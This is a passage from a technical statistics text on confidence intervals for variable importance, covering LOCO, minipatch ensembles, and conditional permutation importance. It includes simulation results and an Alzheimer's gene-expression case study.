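In practice the interval takes little work once the analyst has the cross-fitted predictions. For each observation, let

$$\hat g_i = \big(Y_i - \hat m_{-j}(X_{i,-j})\big)^2 - \big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)^2,$$

using the models trained without that observation's fold. The estimate $\hat\psi_j$ is the mean of the $\hat g_i$, and the 95 per cent interval extends $1.96\,s_g/\sqrt n$ on either side, where $s_g$ is their standard deviation.

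As in the first section, this difference has a variance of 0.83 for $X_1$ in the running example if the analyst knows both regressions, so a typical interval with 1,000 observations is $0.19 \pm 0.057$. Estimating the regressions by least squares hardly changes this interval. The fitting error is about $2/n$ for the model with two coefficients and $1.19/n$ for the model with one, so the bias in the importance is about $-0.8/n$. With five folds, each model trains on 800 observations, and the bias is about $-0.001$.

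On the $R^2$ scale the estimated variance of $Y$ also contributes some uncertainty. Williamson gives the influence function, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{(Y - m_{-j})^2 - (Y - m)^2 - \psi_j^{R^2}\,(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y])^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $\psi_j^{R^2}$ is the $R^2$ importance. In the example the interval is $0.040 \pm 0.012$, almost exactly what one would get by dividing the first interval by 4.8.

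Correlation makes the interval wider relative to the importance, because it reduces the importance much more than the standard error. If the features were independent, $X_1$ would have an index of 1 and the interval would be $1 \pm 0.15$. With a correlation of 0.99, the index is 0.020 and the interval is $0.020 \pm 0.018$. At that correlation, a fitting error of 0.018, like that of $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ in the original example, would be nearly as large as the index.

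The R package vimp, which Williamson (2025) describes in *Introduction to vimp*, computes these estimates for $R^2$, accuracy and AUC.

### Coverage in simulations

Williamson and colleagues report that their procedure performs well in simulations. Williamson's dissertation includes a demanding test with 15 features, six of which affect the outcome through steps, powers and a cosine. The regressions use gradient boosted trees, which are not guaranteed to converge at the required rate. For each of three groups of five features, the corrected interval's coverage rises towards 95 per cent as the sample grows from 100 to 1,000, and it always exceeds the uncorrected interval's coverage. When features are correlated within groups, some bias remains for the group with the strongest correlation, 0.85. Williamson concludes that analysts may do better to assess correlated features together than one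 at a time.

Having many irrelevant features causes more serious problems. Zhao and Williamson simulate 200 datasets, each with 1,000 observations of 60 independent features. The log-odds of the outcome are $2X_1 - 2X_2$, so the other 58 features are noise. The importance of $X_1$, measured as a difference in mean squared error, is 0.071. They estimate it with three algorithms, using sample splitting. The actual standard deviations in this table follow from their reported biases and mean squared errors.

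| Algorithm | Mean estimate | Average standard error | Actual standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.072 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 88% |
| Linear regression | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 90% |
| Random forest | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 57.5% |

The intervals from the three algorithms miss for different reasons. Logistic regression has the right form for the full model and almost no bias, but its standard error is about a quarter too small. The formula accounts only for sampling error, and variation from training apparently still matters when 60 coefficients are estimated from part of 1,000 observations. This variation should become negligible with more data.

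The forest's standard error is more accurate, but its estimates are too low by 0.012, or 1.7 standard errors. That bias alone would reduce coverage to about 60 per cent, so the fitting error explains nearly all of the shortfall. The negative sign also fits the formula for the difference between the two squared errors, which gives a negative bias when the full forest is further from its target than the reduced one. Whether more data would help depends on how quickly the 58 useless features stop affecting the forest's predictions as the sample grows.

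Linear regression has the highest coverage of the three, but only because its intervals are wide. It cannot represent the curved relation between the features and the probability, and the importance of $X_1$ for fitted linear models is about 0.057. With enough data, its intervals would narrow around that value and almost never contain 0.071.

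## Leave-one-covariate-out intervals for the trained model

The population interval often missed for the random forest because the forest's predictions were too far from the best possible ones. An analyst who can't count on a model being that good can ask a more modest question: how much worse does the retrained model $\hat f_{-j}$ predict than the trained model $\hat f$, whatever the quality of either? The target is then

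$$\Delta_j = R(\hat f_{-j}) - R(\hat f),$$

where $R$ is the expected loss on new data. This is the LOCO importance for one particular pair of models.

### Splitting the data

Tibshirani (2018), in *LOCO*, describes a method that Jing Lei, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2016. The analyst

1. splits the rows at random into a training part and a test part;
2. runs the algorithm on the training part, then runs it again without column $j$;
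3. subtracts the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss on each test row;
4. computes an interval from these differences.

The population interval required the fitting error, $R(\hat f) - R(m)$, to be small compared with the standard error, so the regressions had to converge quickly. For the trained model, the fitting error is part of the target. Given the training part, both models are fixed functions, and the differences on the test rows are independent draws with mean exactly $\Delta_j$. The usual interval for a mean is then valid in large samples if the differences have a positive, finite variance. This holds even for the nearest-neighbour rule. Its estimate of 0.38 is the correct LOCO importance for models of that kind, although it is twice the total Sobol index.

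Tibshirani uses the median difference in absolute error instead of the mean, which guarantees coverage in samples of any size. Each test row's difference falls below the median with probability one half, so the number of rows below it behaves like the number of heads in fair coin flips. With 100 test rows, the range from the 40th smallest difference to the 61st contains the median 96 per cent of the time, for any continuous distribution. But if a feature greatly improves predictions for 40 per cent of patients and slightly worsens them for the rest, its median importance is negative, although its mean importance may be large.

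In *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting for High-Dimensional, Assumption-Lean Inference*, Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell (2019) prove a coverage guarantee that holds uniformly over procedures for selecting and fitting a model. They want this generality because real analyses involve plotting, removing outliers and choosing among competing models, and few theories could describe all of that. The analyst can also use the training part of the data to decide which features to test, and then needs to correct only for the number of features selected.

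Splitting the data leaves fewer rows for both training and testing. In the running example with 1,000 rows, an even split leaves 500 for testing, so the interval for $X_1$ extends about 0.080 on either side, compared with 0.057 for cross-fitting. Training on 750 rows gives a better model but widens the interval to about 0.113 on either side. Rinaldo and colleagues call this a trade-off between prediction accuracy and inferential accuracy. The trade-off matters little for a regression with two coefficients, but a lot for a flexible model that is still improving with more data.

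Results also depend on the algorithm. Tibshirani simulates 200 observations of 500 features, only five of which affect the outcome. The lasso selects all five along with 16 irrelevant features, and a sparse additive model selects all five along with three irrelevant ones. For a random forest, Tibshirani examines 20 features, which include only three of the five.

### Minipatch ensembles

Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, use every row for both training and testing. Their predictor is an average of many small models, each trained on a *minipatch*, a random subset of rows and columns. For $n$ rows and $p$ features, their method, LOCO-MP, works as follows:

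1. Draw $b$ rows and $c$ features at random and train a model on them. Repeat this $K$ times. The ensemble's prediction is the average over all $K$ models.
2. For row $i$, average the predictions of only those models that did not train on row $i$.
3. Average again over the models that trained on neither row $i$ nor feature $j$.
4. Subtract the loss of the first average from the loss of the second. The mean of these differences over all rows is the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$ is its standard error.

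With 500 rows and 200 features, 10,000 models might each be trained on a minipatch of 22 rows and 14 features. About 9,560 of them are then trained without any given row, and about 8,890 without either that row or a given feature. Steps 2 to 4 need no further training. Refitting without each row in turn would take 100,500 full-size models, because each of the 500 rows needs one model with all the features and 200 models that each drop one feature.

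The differences are no longer independent, because any two rows' predictions come from nearly the same models. Gan and colleagues therefore rely on a central limit theorem for cross-validation, which requires the algorithm to be *stable*, meaning that its predictions hardly change when a single row changes. Averaging provides this stability for any base model. Each row appears in a fraction $b/n$ of the minipatches, so if two small models never differ by more than $B$, changing one row can move the ensemble's prediction by at most about $bB/n$. This change must be small compared with the standard error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so $b$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The method does not require the ensemble to approach the best predictor.

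In their simulations, Gan and colleagues set $b = \sqrt n$, which is just outside this condition. They also prove coverage for a version that adds a small constant to the standard error, which allows larger minipatches and features whose differences have vanishing variance. But at 500 observations, the constant they use is about a millionth of $B$, so it barely changes the interval. For a useless feature among 200, nominal 90 per cent intervals had coverage near 90 per cent with 250 to 2,000 observations. Each coverage estimate comes from 50 repetitions, so it has a standard error of about four percentage points.

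### What minipatches do to the importance

Because each small model sees few features, the ensemble's importances can be far from the population values. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the outcome is linear, and each small model estimates its own coefficients well. A feature with coefficient $\beta$ appears in a share $\gamma = c/p$ of the models, so the ensemble gives it an average coefficient of $\gamma\beta$. The missing part adds $(1-\gamma)^2\beta^2$ to the expected squared loss. Without the feature, the loss is higher by the full $\beta^2$, so the importance is approximately

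$$\beta^2 - (1-\gamma)^2\beta^2 = \gamma(2-\gamma)\beta^2.$$

With 14 of 200 features per minipatch, this is $0.135\beta^2$, while the total Sobol index is $\beta^2$. Gan and colleagues derive a more exact formula with a small negative term, which makes the importance of a useless feature slightly negative. The term arises because minipatches that leave out one feature include each of the others slightly more often.

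Correlation can also raise a useless feature's importance. Suppose a second feature is an exact copy of the first. Each then has a total Sobol index of zero. But most minipatches that contain one copy don't contain the other, so removing a copy reduces the number of models that have the information. By the same calculation, each copy has an importance of about $0.117\beta^2$, nearly as much as an independent feature. Gan and colleagues see this as an advantage, since correlation no longer makes two useful features both look unimportant. But an irrelevant feature can also look important because it is correlated with a relevant one. In their simulations, a useless feature with a correlation of 0.5 with a relevant one was significant more often than the nominal 10 per cent.

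They also compare how well different methods select the relevant features among 200, using 500 observations. The F1 score in the table is 1 if a method selects exactly the relevant features and 0 if it selects none of them. The minipatch ensembles use single trees, while data splitting uses a random forest.

| Outcome and base model | LOCO-MP | Data splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression data, trees | 0.93 | 0.00 |
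| Linear regression data, ridge regression | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Non-linear regression data, trees | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Non-linear regression data, ridge regression | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Linear classification data, trees | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Linear classification data, logistic ridge regression | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The gains are large for classification and for trees on linear data, but small or absent in some other cases. The time saved also varies. For regression with trees, LOCO-MP took 24 seconds and data splitting took 739, but with ridge regression they took 21 and 24 seconds, respectively.

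The same trained ensemble can measure interactions. *iLOCO* (2025) adds the importances of two features and subtracts the importance of removing both. In the first section's example, where the outcome depends on whether two coins match, the population value is $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.25$. For exact copies with coefficient $\beta$, it is $0 + 0 - \beta^2$. Allen (2025) points out in *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning* that a negative value can therefore indicate features that duplicate each other.

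### Sampling promising features more often

Uniform sampling wastes most of the ensemble when few features matter. If five of 500 features are relevant and each minipatch has 24 features, about 78 per cent of the small models contain none of the five. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) addresses this with a sampling scheme that Liu and Zheng developed for feature selection in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026).

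The first round samples features uniformly and computes the average LOCO score $\bar\Delta_j$ of every feature. The next round includes feature $j$ with probability

$$q_j = c\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_j = \min\Big(\bar\Delta_j - \min_k \bar\Delta_k + \frac{0.1}{p},\; t\Big).$$

Subtracting the lowest score prevents negative weights, the small constant gives every feature some chance of being sampled, and the cap $t$ keeps each probability at or below 0.9. Cheng and Zheng run five rounds, with 2,000 minipatches in each of the first four and 10,000 in the last. The last ensemble is the predictor, and its leave-one-out differences give the intervals as in LOCO-MP.

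This reuse of the data leaks information. Suppose that in row 17 an irrelevant feature happens to predict the outcome well. The row raises that feature's score, so the feature appears in more of the final models. To evaluate row 17, the method averages only models that did not train on it, but the row has already influenced which features those models use. Choosing features on a whole dataset before cross-validating a model is a mistake for the same reason. Because of this leak, the central limit theorem for cross-validation no longer applies directly.

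Cheng and Zheng repair the argument by comparing the actual sampling probabilities with those from a hypothetical run without row $i$. If the two sets differ by much less than $1/\sqrt n$, the proof can use the hypothetical ones, and the cross-validation theorem applies again. The two runs can differ in each round because they start the round with different probabilities and because row $i$ directly affects the scores in the actual run. The proof tracks both effects across rounds.

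The direct effect is harder to bound because the feature subsets come from probabilities that depend on row $i$. Cheng and Zheng rewrite the effect of removing row $i$ as an average over swaps with other rows. For each swap, they use the probabilities from a run without either row. Given the remaining data, the change from a swap has mean zero and is rarely large, so they can bound it. For stable base models such as ridge regression, the two sets of probabilities then differ by roughly $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on $c$ and the number of rounds.

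That factor is large. For $T$ rounds, the theorem requires $n$ to be much greater than $c^{8(T-1)}$ times other terms. The smaller simulations use 15 features per minipatch and five rounds, which makes the factor $15^{32}$, or about $10^{37}$. The theorem therefore gives no real assurance for a few hundred observations. Cheng and Zheng call the condition mild because it grows only as a power of $\log p$ if $c$ grows as $\log p$, but this describes the limit. For trees, which have no comparable stability guarantee, $b$ must also be well below $\sqrt n$, but the simulations set $b$ to $n^{0.8}$, or 69 of 200 rows. The evidence for coverage in practice must therefore come from the simulations.

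### Coverage, prediction and power

The simulations use five relevant features, with coefficients from 2.5 down to 1, and 45 or 495 irrelevant ones. With 50 features in total, Cheng and Zheng check the coverage of nominal 90 per cent intervals for the weakest relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, at 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. Coverage is at the nominal level in most settings and below it in a few.

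They attribute the shortfalls to error in the true importances, each of which they measured on only 10,000 new observations. This error would lower measured coverage to about 87 per cent at 2,000 observations, but by less than half a percentage point at 200. After they adjusted for it, coverage reached the nominal level in almost all settings. With 100 repetitions per setting, shortfalls of a few percentage points would be hard to detect anyway.

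With 200 observations, LOCO-AdaMP predicted better than both LOCO-MP and models trained on half or three-quarters of the data. In many settings it also beat the same kind of model trained on all the data. Its advantage was greatest with 500 features.

To compare power, Cheng and Zheng varied the coefficient of the fifth feature from 0 to 5 and tested the feature at the 10 per cent level. LOCO-AdaMP detected weak effects more often than the other methods and rejected in less than 10 per cent of samples when the coefficient was zero. In one version, the fifth feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the sixth, but the sixth was also irrelevant. The test at zero therefore doesn't show how often LOCO-AdaMP would select an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one, a case that uniform minipatches handled poorly.

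### Genes and cognition in Alzheimer's disease

Cheng and Zheng apply the method to 507 participants in ROSMAP, a long-running study of ageing and dementia. The features are the activity levels of 86 genes in brain tissue taken after death, and the outcome is a score for overall cognition. They randomly split the participants ten times, each time using 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. LOCO-AdaMP's prediction error is about 20 to 30 per cent lower than that of LOCO-MP and data splitting.

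LOCO-AdaMP selected two genes, RP11-599B13.6 and AL162497.1, in all ten splits, and a third, TTTY14, in one. Data splitting and four methods with other targets, including that of Williamson and colleagues, selected no gene in five or more splits. A random forest using only LOCO-AdaMP's top two genes predicted better than forests built on the top genes from any other method.

The agreement across splits is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two training sets share about 70 per cent of their participants. Cheng and Zheng report that the earlier minipatch analysis also found all three genes significant. But for the same study, Allen lists ZFP36, TTTY14 and RNU1-9 as the genes discovered, and only TTTY14 appears in both lists. TTTY14 is on the Y chromosome, so its apparent importance could partly reflect differences between men and women.

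### The trained model or the population

Tibshirani calls the dependence on the training data LOCO's "biggest unresolved downside". An interval from one split describes only the models trained in that split. A more natural target would be the learning algorithm's average importance over training sets, but the interval may not be centred on that average, even in large samples. Repeating the split doesn't solve this, because each interval covers a different value and there is no obvious way to combine them. Inference for the average without assumptions about the distribution was still an open problem when Tibshirani spoke in 2018.

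How much the choice of target matters depends on the errors in the regressions. For the least-squares model $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, the LOCO importance of $X_1$ is 0.173, compared with 0.19 in the population. With 1,000 test rows the standard error is 0.037, so a typical interval contains both values. In the 60-feature simulation of Zhao and Williamson, however, the forest's bias was larger than its standard error. An interval could cover the importance for such a forest but miss the population importance. Conclusions about the population therefore still require the rate conditions, even when the interval targets the trained model.

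Minipatches can widen the gap because the target also depends on the base model and the minipatch sizes, as Zhao and Williamson point out. Gan and colleagues prove that their interval covers the average over training sets for linear models with independent features, and give conditions for other cases. But that average can be $0.135\beta^2$ when the total Sobol index is $\beta^2$. In their defence, Gan and colleagues cite a theorem of Shah and Peters that no test of whether a feature is informative given the others can control type I error for every distribution and still have power. Drawing conclusions about the population therefore requires assumptions about the models or the features.

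Gan and colleagues also reply that the trained model is a useful target when many people will rely on its predictions. Cheng and Zheng add that their model is the one most worth explaining because it predicts best. This is a good argument for minipatches over data splitting. An analyst who splits the data will usually retrain on all of it before deploying a model, so the interval describes a model that nobody uses. With minipatches, the interval describes the ensemble in use. However, its coverage is an average over possible training sets, while the data-splitting interval has its stated coverage for the particular pair of models the analyst trained.

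An auditor using LOCO, like one using restricted shuffling, can miss a lending model's reliance on postcode if other features could take its place. LOCO measures what the lender would lose by rebuilding the model without postcodes. LOCO-AdaMP measures something slightly different, because its reduced model keeps sampling probabilities learned while the feature was available. Cheng and Zheng prefer this because it isolates the feature's effect on the existing ensemble.

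The argument from deployment fits the paper's own case study poorly, because nobody will deploy a model to predict cognition from brain tissue taken after death. Researchers want to know which genes are related to cognitive decline, which is a question about the population.

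## Conditional permutation importance: what it estimates and how the sampler affects it

LOCO trains a second model of the outcome for each feature under study. Conditional permutation importance keeps one outcome model and replaces the feature with a draw from its distribution given the other features, so its second model predicts the feature. This often takes less computation, and it can make the estimate more accurate when the features are easier to predict from one another than the outcome is. How accurate the draws need to be depends on whether the feature's true importance is zero.

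### Shuffling residuals

Carolin Strobl and colleagues introduced the idea in 2008, after pointing out that permutation importance misleads when features are correlated. They proposed shuffling a feature only among rows that resemble each other on the remaining features. Their method finds similar rows from the points at which a random forest's trees split, so it works only for forests. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, use a regression instead, which makes the method work for any outcome model:

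1. Train the outcome model $\hat f$ on the training rows.
2. On the test rows, regress $X_j$ on the other features, for example with a random forest. This gives each row a prediction $\hat\nu_j(x_{i,-j})$ and a residual $r_i = x_{ij} - \hat\nu_j(x_{i,-j})$.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add them back to the predictions. Row $i$ receives $\tilde x_{ij} = \hat\nu_j(x_{i,-j}) + r_{i'}$, where $i'$ is another row.
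4. Compute the loss of $\hat f$ with $\tilde x_{ij}$ in place of $x_{ij}$, and subtract the loss on the original row.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new shuffles, and average over shuffles and rows.

If the feature is weight, someone who weighs 5 kg more than predicted from their height might receive the residual of someone who weighs 3 kg less than predicted. The first person's new weight is still plausible for their height.

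Reyero Lobo and colleagues give a condition under which these draws are valid. The feature must be a function of the others plus independent noise:

$$X_j = \nu_j(X_{-j}) + U, \qquad U \text{ independent of } X_{-j}, \quad \mathbb{E}[U] = 0.$$

Under this condition, the distribution of the draws converges to the true conditional distribution if $\hat\nu_j$ converges to $\nu_j$. Jointly normal features satisfy the condition, but many real features do not. One example is pregnancy status, coded 0 or 1, in a sample where half the people are women and a tenth of the women are pregnant. The regression on sex predicts 0 for men and 0.1 for women, so the residuals are 0 for men, 0.9 for pregnant women and $-0.1$ for other women. Shuffling the residuals gives one man in twenty a pregnancy status of 0.9.

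Chamma and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this problem. It predicts $X_j$ with a random forest and draws the replacement from observed values in the same leaf. If the trees split on sex, the replacement value for a man can only be 0.

An inaccurate regression changes the importance even if the condition holds. In the running example $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where the features have correlation 0.9, the correct slope for predicting $X_1$ from $X_2$ is 0.9. If the analyst uses a slope of $0.9 + d$ with the true regression function of the outcome, the importance is $2(0.19 + d^2)$ instead of 0.38. Small errors therefore have little effect; a slope of 0.8 gives 0.40. With a slope of zero, the residual is the feature itself, so the importance is 2, the same as the ordinary permutation importance.

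Overfitting has the opposite effect and lowers the importance. If the fitted values follow the individual rows so closely that they absorb half of each $U$, shuffling moves only the other half, and the importance falls from 0.38 to 0.095. This is a risk in the procedure above because the forest in step 2 trains on the same rows whose residuals the analyst shuffles. Chamma and colleagues report that tuning the forest, for instance its tree depth, was enough to give well-calibrated p-values. Computing the residuals on held-out rows would be a more direct remedy.

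### False positives with plain and conditional shuffling

Chamma and colleagues use linear models to explain why ordinary permutation importance produces false positives. Suppose $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon$, so that $X_1$ is irrelevant, and the two features again have correlation 0.9. For a fitted model $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, the permutation importance of $X_1$ is

$$1.8\,b_1(1 - b_2).$$

The errors in the two coefficients usually have opposite signs, so this product is usually positive. The models $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ and $-0.3x_1 + 1.3x_2$ both give 0.16. A larger test set shrinks the standard error but not this value, so a test that uses the value as evidence about the population will eventually reject the null hypothesis. With draws from the true conditional distribution, the importance is exactly zero for every $b_1$ and $b_2$.

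Their first experiment has 300 observations of 100 normal features in ten blocks. Features in the same block have a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and one feature from each of the first five blocks affects the outcome, through a linear term, a logarithm and a product. The outcome model is a neural network. Over 100 runs at each correlation, conditional shuffling kept the type I error at the intended 5 per cent, while the error with plain shuffling rose above 5 per cent as the correlation increased. Both methods ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones almost equally well, so plain shuffling mainly harmed the p-values.

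The same pattern held with 50 features, a correlation of 0.8 and 100 to 1,000 observations. Chamma and colleagues generated the outcome in five ways, including a classification problem and a model with only interactions, and only conditional shuffling controlled the type I error in all five. In a wider comparison at 1,000 observations, LOCO was also reliable, but the original forest method of Strobl and colleagues was not consistently reliable. Conditional shuffling had high power when the outcome model was a neural network but low power when it was a random forest, which predicted interactions less well.

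Chamma and colleagues also predict age, cognition, mood and habits such as smoking for 8,357 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. For age, 66 brain measurements were important under plain shuffling, but 16 of these were not under conditional shuffling. They attribute the difference to correlations between brain measurements. But when they kept the real features and simulated the outcome, both methods controlled the type I error, because most of the features were only weakly correlated. Some of the 16 may therefore be real predictors of age that add too little to the other measurements for conditional shuffling to detect.

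### Twice the total Sobol index

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou claimed in 2021 that drawing a feature conditionally gives the same importance as dropping it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues correct this by showing that the two importances differ by the factor of $1 + 1/k$ from the first section, where $k$ is the number of draws averaged.

To derive the factor, fix the values of the other features. The best prediction $m(X)$ still varies with $X_j$. Call its variance $v$. Each conditional draw produces another prediction from the same distribution, independent of the first. The expected squared difference between $m(X)$ and an average of $k$ such predictions is $v$, from $m(X)$ itself, plus $v/k$, from the average. The mean of $v$ over the population is the total Sobol index, so the importance is

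$$\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\Big)\psi_j.$$

In the running example, $v$ is 0.19 for every value of $X_2$. One draw gives 0.38, two give 0.285, ten give 0.209 and a hundred give 0.192.

The factor is specific to squared loss. In the first section's example of two fair coins, where $Y = 1$ when they differ, each coin has an index of 0.25 under squared loss, and a single conditional draw gives 0.5. If the loss is instead 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, removing a coin raises the error rate from 0 to 0.5, and replacing it with a random flip does the same, so no correction is needed.

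The factor also suggests an estimator, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues call *Sobol-CPI* ("CPI" here stands for conditional permutation importance). It rests on the fact that the best prediction without $X_j$ is the average of the best prediction with it:

$$m_{-j}(X_{-j}) = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_{-j}].$$

For each test row, the analyst adds $k$ different residuals to $\hat\nu_j(x_{i,-j})$, predicts the outcome for each resulting value and averages the predictions. This average takes the place of LOCO's retrained model. The estimate is

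$$\hat\psi_j = \frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\Big(y_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\hat f\big(\tilde x_{ij}^{(l)}, x_{i,-j}\big)\Big)^2 - \big(y_i - \hat f(x_i)\big)^2\right].$$

With $k = 1$, this is half the conditional permutation importance. For classification, the analyst averages the predicted probabilities and checks whether the average exceeds one half.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that Sobol-CPI is efficient if the number of draws grows with the sample size. It then has the same influence function as the estimator of Williamson and colleagues, and the usual interval from row-by-row differences is valid when the importance is positive. Most of the conditions are also the same. The main difference is that the error of the regression of the feature, $\hat\nu_j$, must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, instead of the error of the outcome regression without the feature.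 The theorem also needs the additive-noise condition and a regression function that is nowhere too steep. The averaging error must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so the number of draws should grow faster than $\sqrt n$.

This exchange helps most when the outcome depends on the features in a complicated way but the features are related to each other in a simple way, as they may be when one instrument measures all of them. Rows without a recorded outcome can also help to fit $\hat\nu_j$. The method suits additive models because the regression without $X_j$ may not be additive, and the analyst never has to fit it.

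The savings depend on the same assumption. If predicting $X_j$ well takes a model as large as the outcome model, the analyst saves nothing by avoiding the refit.

### Double robustness at zero importance

Suppose $X_j$ is irrelevant, meaning that $Y$ is independent of it given the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that conditional permutation importance then converges to zero if either the sampler or the outcome model is good enough. They call this double robustness.

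With a perfect sampler, a row with a replaced value of $X_j$ has the same joint distribution as the original row, including the outcome. Any model therefore has the same expected loss on both, however badly it predicts. If a model ignores $X_j$, the replacement value doesn't change its predictions, however unrealistic that value is.

If the model and the sampler are both slightly wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the model is $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, the outcome is $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon$, and the sampler uses a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Half of the conditional permutation importance is then 0.0018, compared with 0.081 for half of the ordinary permutation importance.

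LOCO lacks this protection, because its estimate is correct only if the squared errors of the reduced and full models cancel. The full model $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ has a squared error of 0.018. With a perfect reduced model, LOCO gives $-0.018$, and with a reduced model whose squared error is 0.05, it gives 0.032. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the errors rarely cancel because the algorithm optimises each model separately and may stop at solutions of different quality, and because models with different numbers of features typically have different errors.

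The proof requires that changing an irrelevant feature have almost no effect on the outcome model's prediction at any point, including points far from the data. A forest can fail this requirement even if it predicts well where there are data, because its predictions may still depend on an irrelevant feature where there are none.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues check this condition by shuffling. They simulate 1,000 observations with $Y = X_1^2$ plus noise and an irrelevant $X_2$ whose correlation with $X_1$ is as high as 0.9. For most of the standard algorithms they try, the permutation importance of $X_2$ is close to zero, but support vector regression and nearest neighbours respond slightly to $X_2$ at the highest correlations. On real data with an artificial irrelevant feature, neural networks also respond to that feature when the correlation is high. The outcome model is therefore least dependable,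 and a good sampler matters most, when correlation is high.

The guarantee covers only irrelevant features. For a relevant feature, a bad sampler gives the wrong importance even if the outcome model is perfect. For example, the sampler with a slope of zero gives a value of 2.

#### How fast the bias disappears

For linear models and normal features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues also compare the rates. Let $\hat b_j$ be the fitted coefficient of the irrelevant feature. Averaged over training sets, half of conditional permutation importance is

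$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat b_j^2\big] \times \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\nu_j - \nu_j)^2\big].$$

Each factor shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training rows, so the bias shrinks as $1/n^2$, compared with $1/n$ for LOCO. With two features, 100 training rows and a noise variance of 1, an irrelevant feature's average score is about 0.0001 for half the conditional permutation importance and $-0.010$ for LOCO.

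The proof assumes that the analyst fits the outcome model and the sampler on separate samples. For any one pair of fits, the score also contains a product of three estimation errors. This term typically has size $n^{-3/2}$, larger than $n^{-2}$, although Reyero Lobo and colleagues call it negligible. It averages to zero across training sets when the samples are separate, so the faster rate describes the average bias, not the error to expect from one dataset.

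LOCO's average bias is also negative here, which would make false positives rarer, but its variability is a larger problem. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulate data with 20 features and only 50 training rows, and compute the scores of an irrelevant feature in 1,000 runs. The scores from conditional draws stay closer to zero than LOCO's, and LOCO does worse still when its two models train on separate samples.

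### Few draws or many

The number of draws, $k$, changes how errors in the outcome model affect the estimate. The table gives the value to which Sobol-CPI converges for three fitted models as the test set grows, assuming a perfect sampler. As before, the features have correlation 0.9.

| True regression function | Fitted model | True index of $X_1$ | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
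| $x_1 + x_2$ | $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ | 0.19 | 0.247 | 0.186 | 0.174 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | $0.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$ | 0.19 | 0.133 | 0.166 | 0.172 |
| $x_2$ | $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ | 0 | 0 | −0.014 | −0.017 |

When the feature matters, one draw gives a value proportional to its fitted coefficient, so a coefficient that is 30 per cent too high makes the importance 30 per cent too high. With 100 draws, the two wrong models give almost the same value, close to the 0.172 that LOCO gives for both if its reduced model is perfect. They agree because the averaged prediction is nearly the best one available without $X_1$, and the loss is flat near its minimum. The loss from a single draw is not flat in this way, because the outcome model does not minimise the loss on the redrawn data. An interval from a single draw therefore describes the fitted model unless the analyst corrects it with the influence function of the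 permuted loss.

When the feature is irrelevant, one draw gives exactly zero and many draws give a small negative value. In this linear case, that negative value is $-0.19\hat b_1^2$, which averages about $-1/n$ over training sets, the same rate as LOCO's. The $1/n^2$ rate therefore applies only to a single draw.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the number of draws, since few draws are better for variable selection and many are better for measuring importance. The differences are modest in their simulations. With 10,000 observations, more draws slightly improve the estimate for a relevant feature and slightly worsen it for an irrelevant one. Even with many draws, Sobol-CPI uses only one fitted outcome model, so it avoids the variation that comes from optimising two flexible models separately. An analyst who wants both to select variables and to measure their importance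 could fit the models once and compute the score with one draw and again with a hundred, since further draws require only more predictions.

### A simulation with 50 features

The main simulation uses 50 normal features in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and more distant pairs are less correlated. The outcome is $X_0X_1$ when $X_2$ is positive and $2X_3X_4$ when $X_2$ is negative, so 45 features are irrelevant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues predict the outcome with an ensemble of random forests, gradient boosting, the lasso and support vector machines, and predict each feature from the others with the much simpler lasso alone. They compare Sobol-CPI with 1 and 100 draws, the same estimators with a sampler that assumes normal features, and two versions of LOCO.

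For $X_0$, whose true index is 0.32, the estimates from all of these methods approach the same value as the sample grows. This supports the claim that LOCO and rescaled conditional permutation importance measure the same quantity. For irrelevant features such as $X_6$, the scores from conditional draws stay close to zero, while the LOCO scores vary much more. Sobol-CPI also separates relevant from irrelevant features better, and it is faster because it refits a lasso instead of the whole ensemble. In a similar simulation with gradient boosting and 10,000 observations, LOCO is about as accurate as Sobol-CPI for relevant features but has a large bias for irrelevant ones.

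These simulations suit the method well. Normal features satisfy the additive-noise condition, and each is a linear function of the others plus noise, so the lasso has the right form. Ordinary permutation importance also gives the irrelevant features scores near zero in the main simulation, which suggests the ensemble made little use of them. The results are therefore good evidence against refitting flexible models, but weaker evidence about what happens when the sampler is poor.

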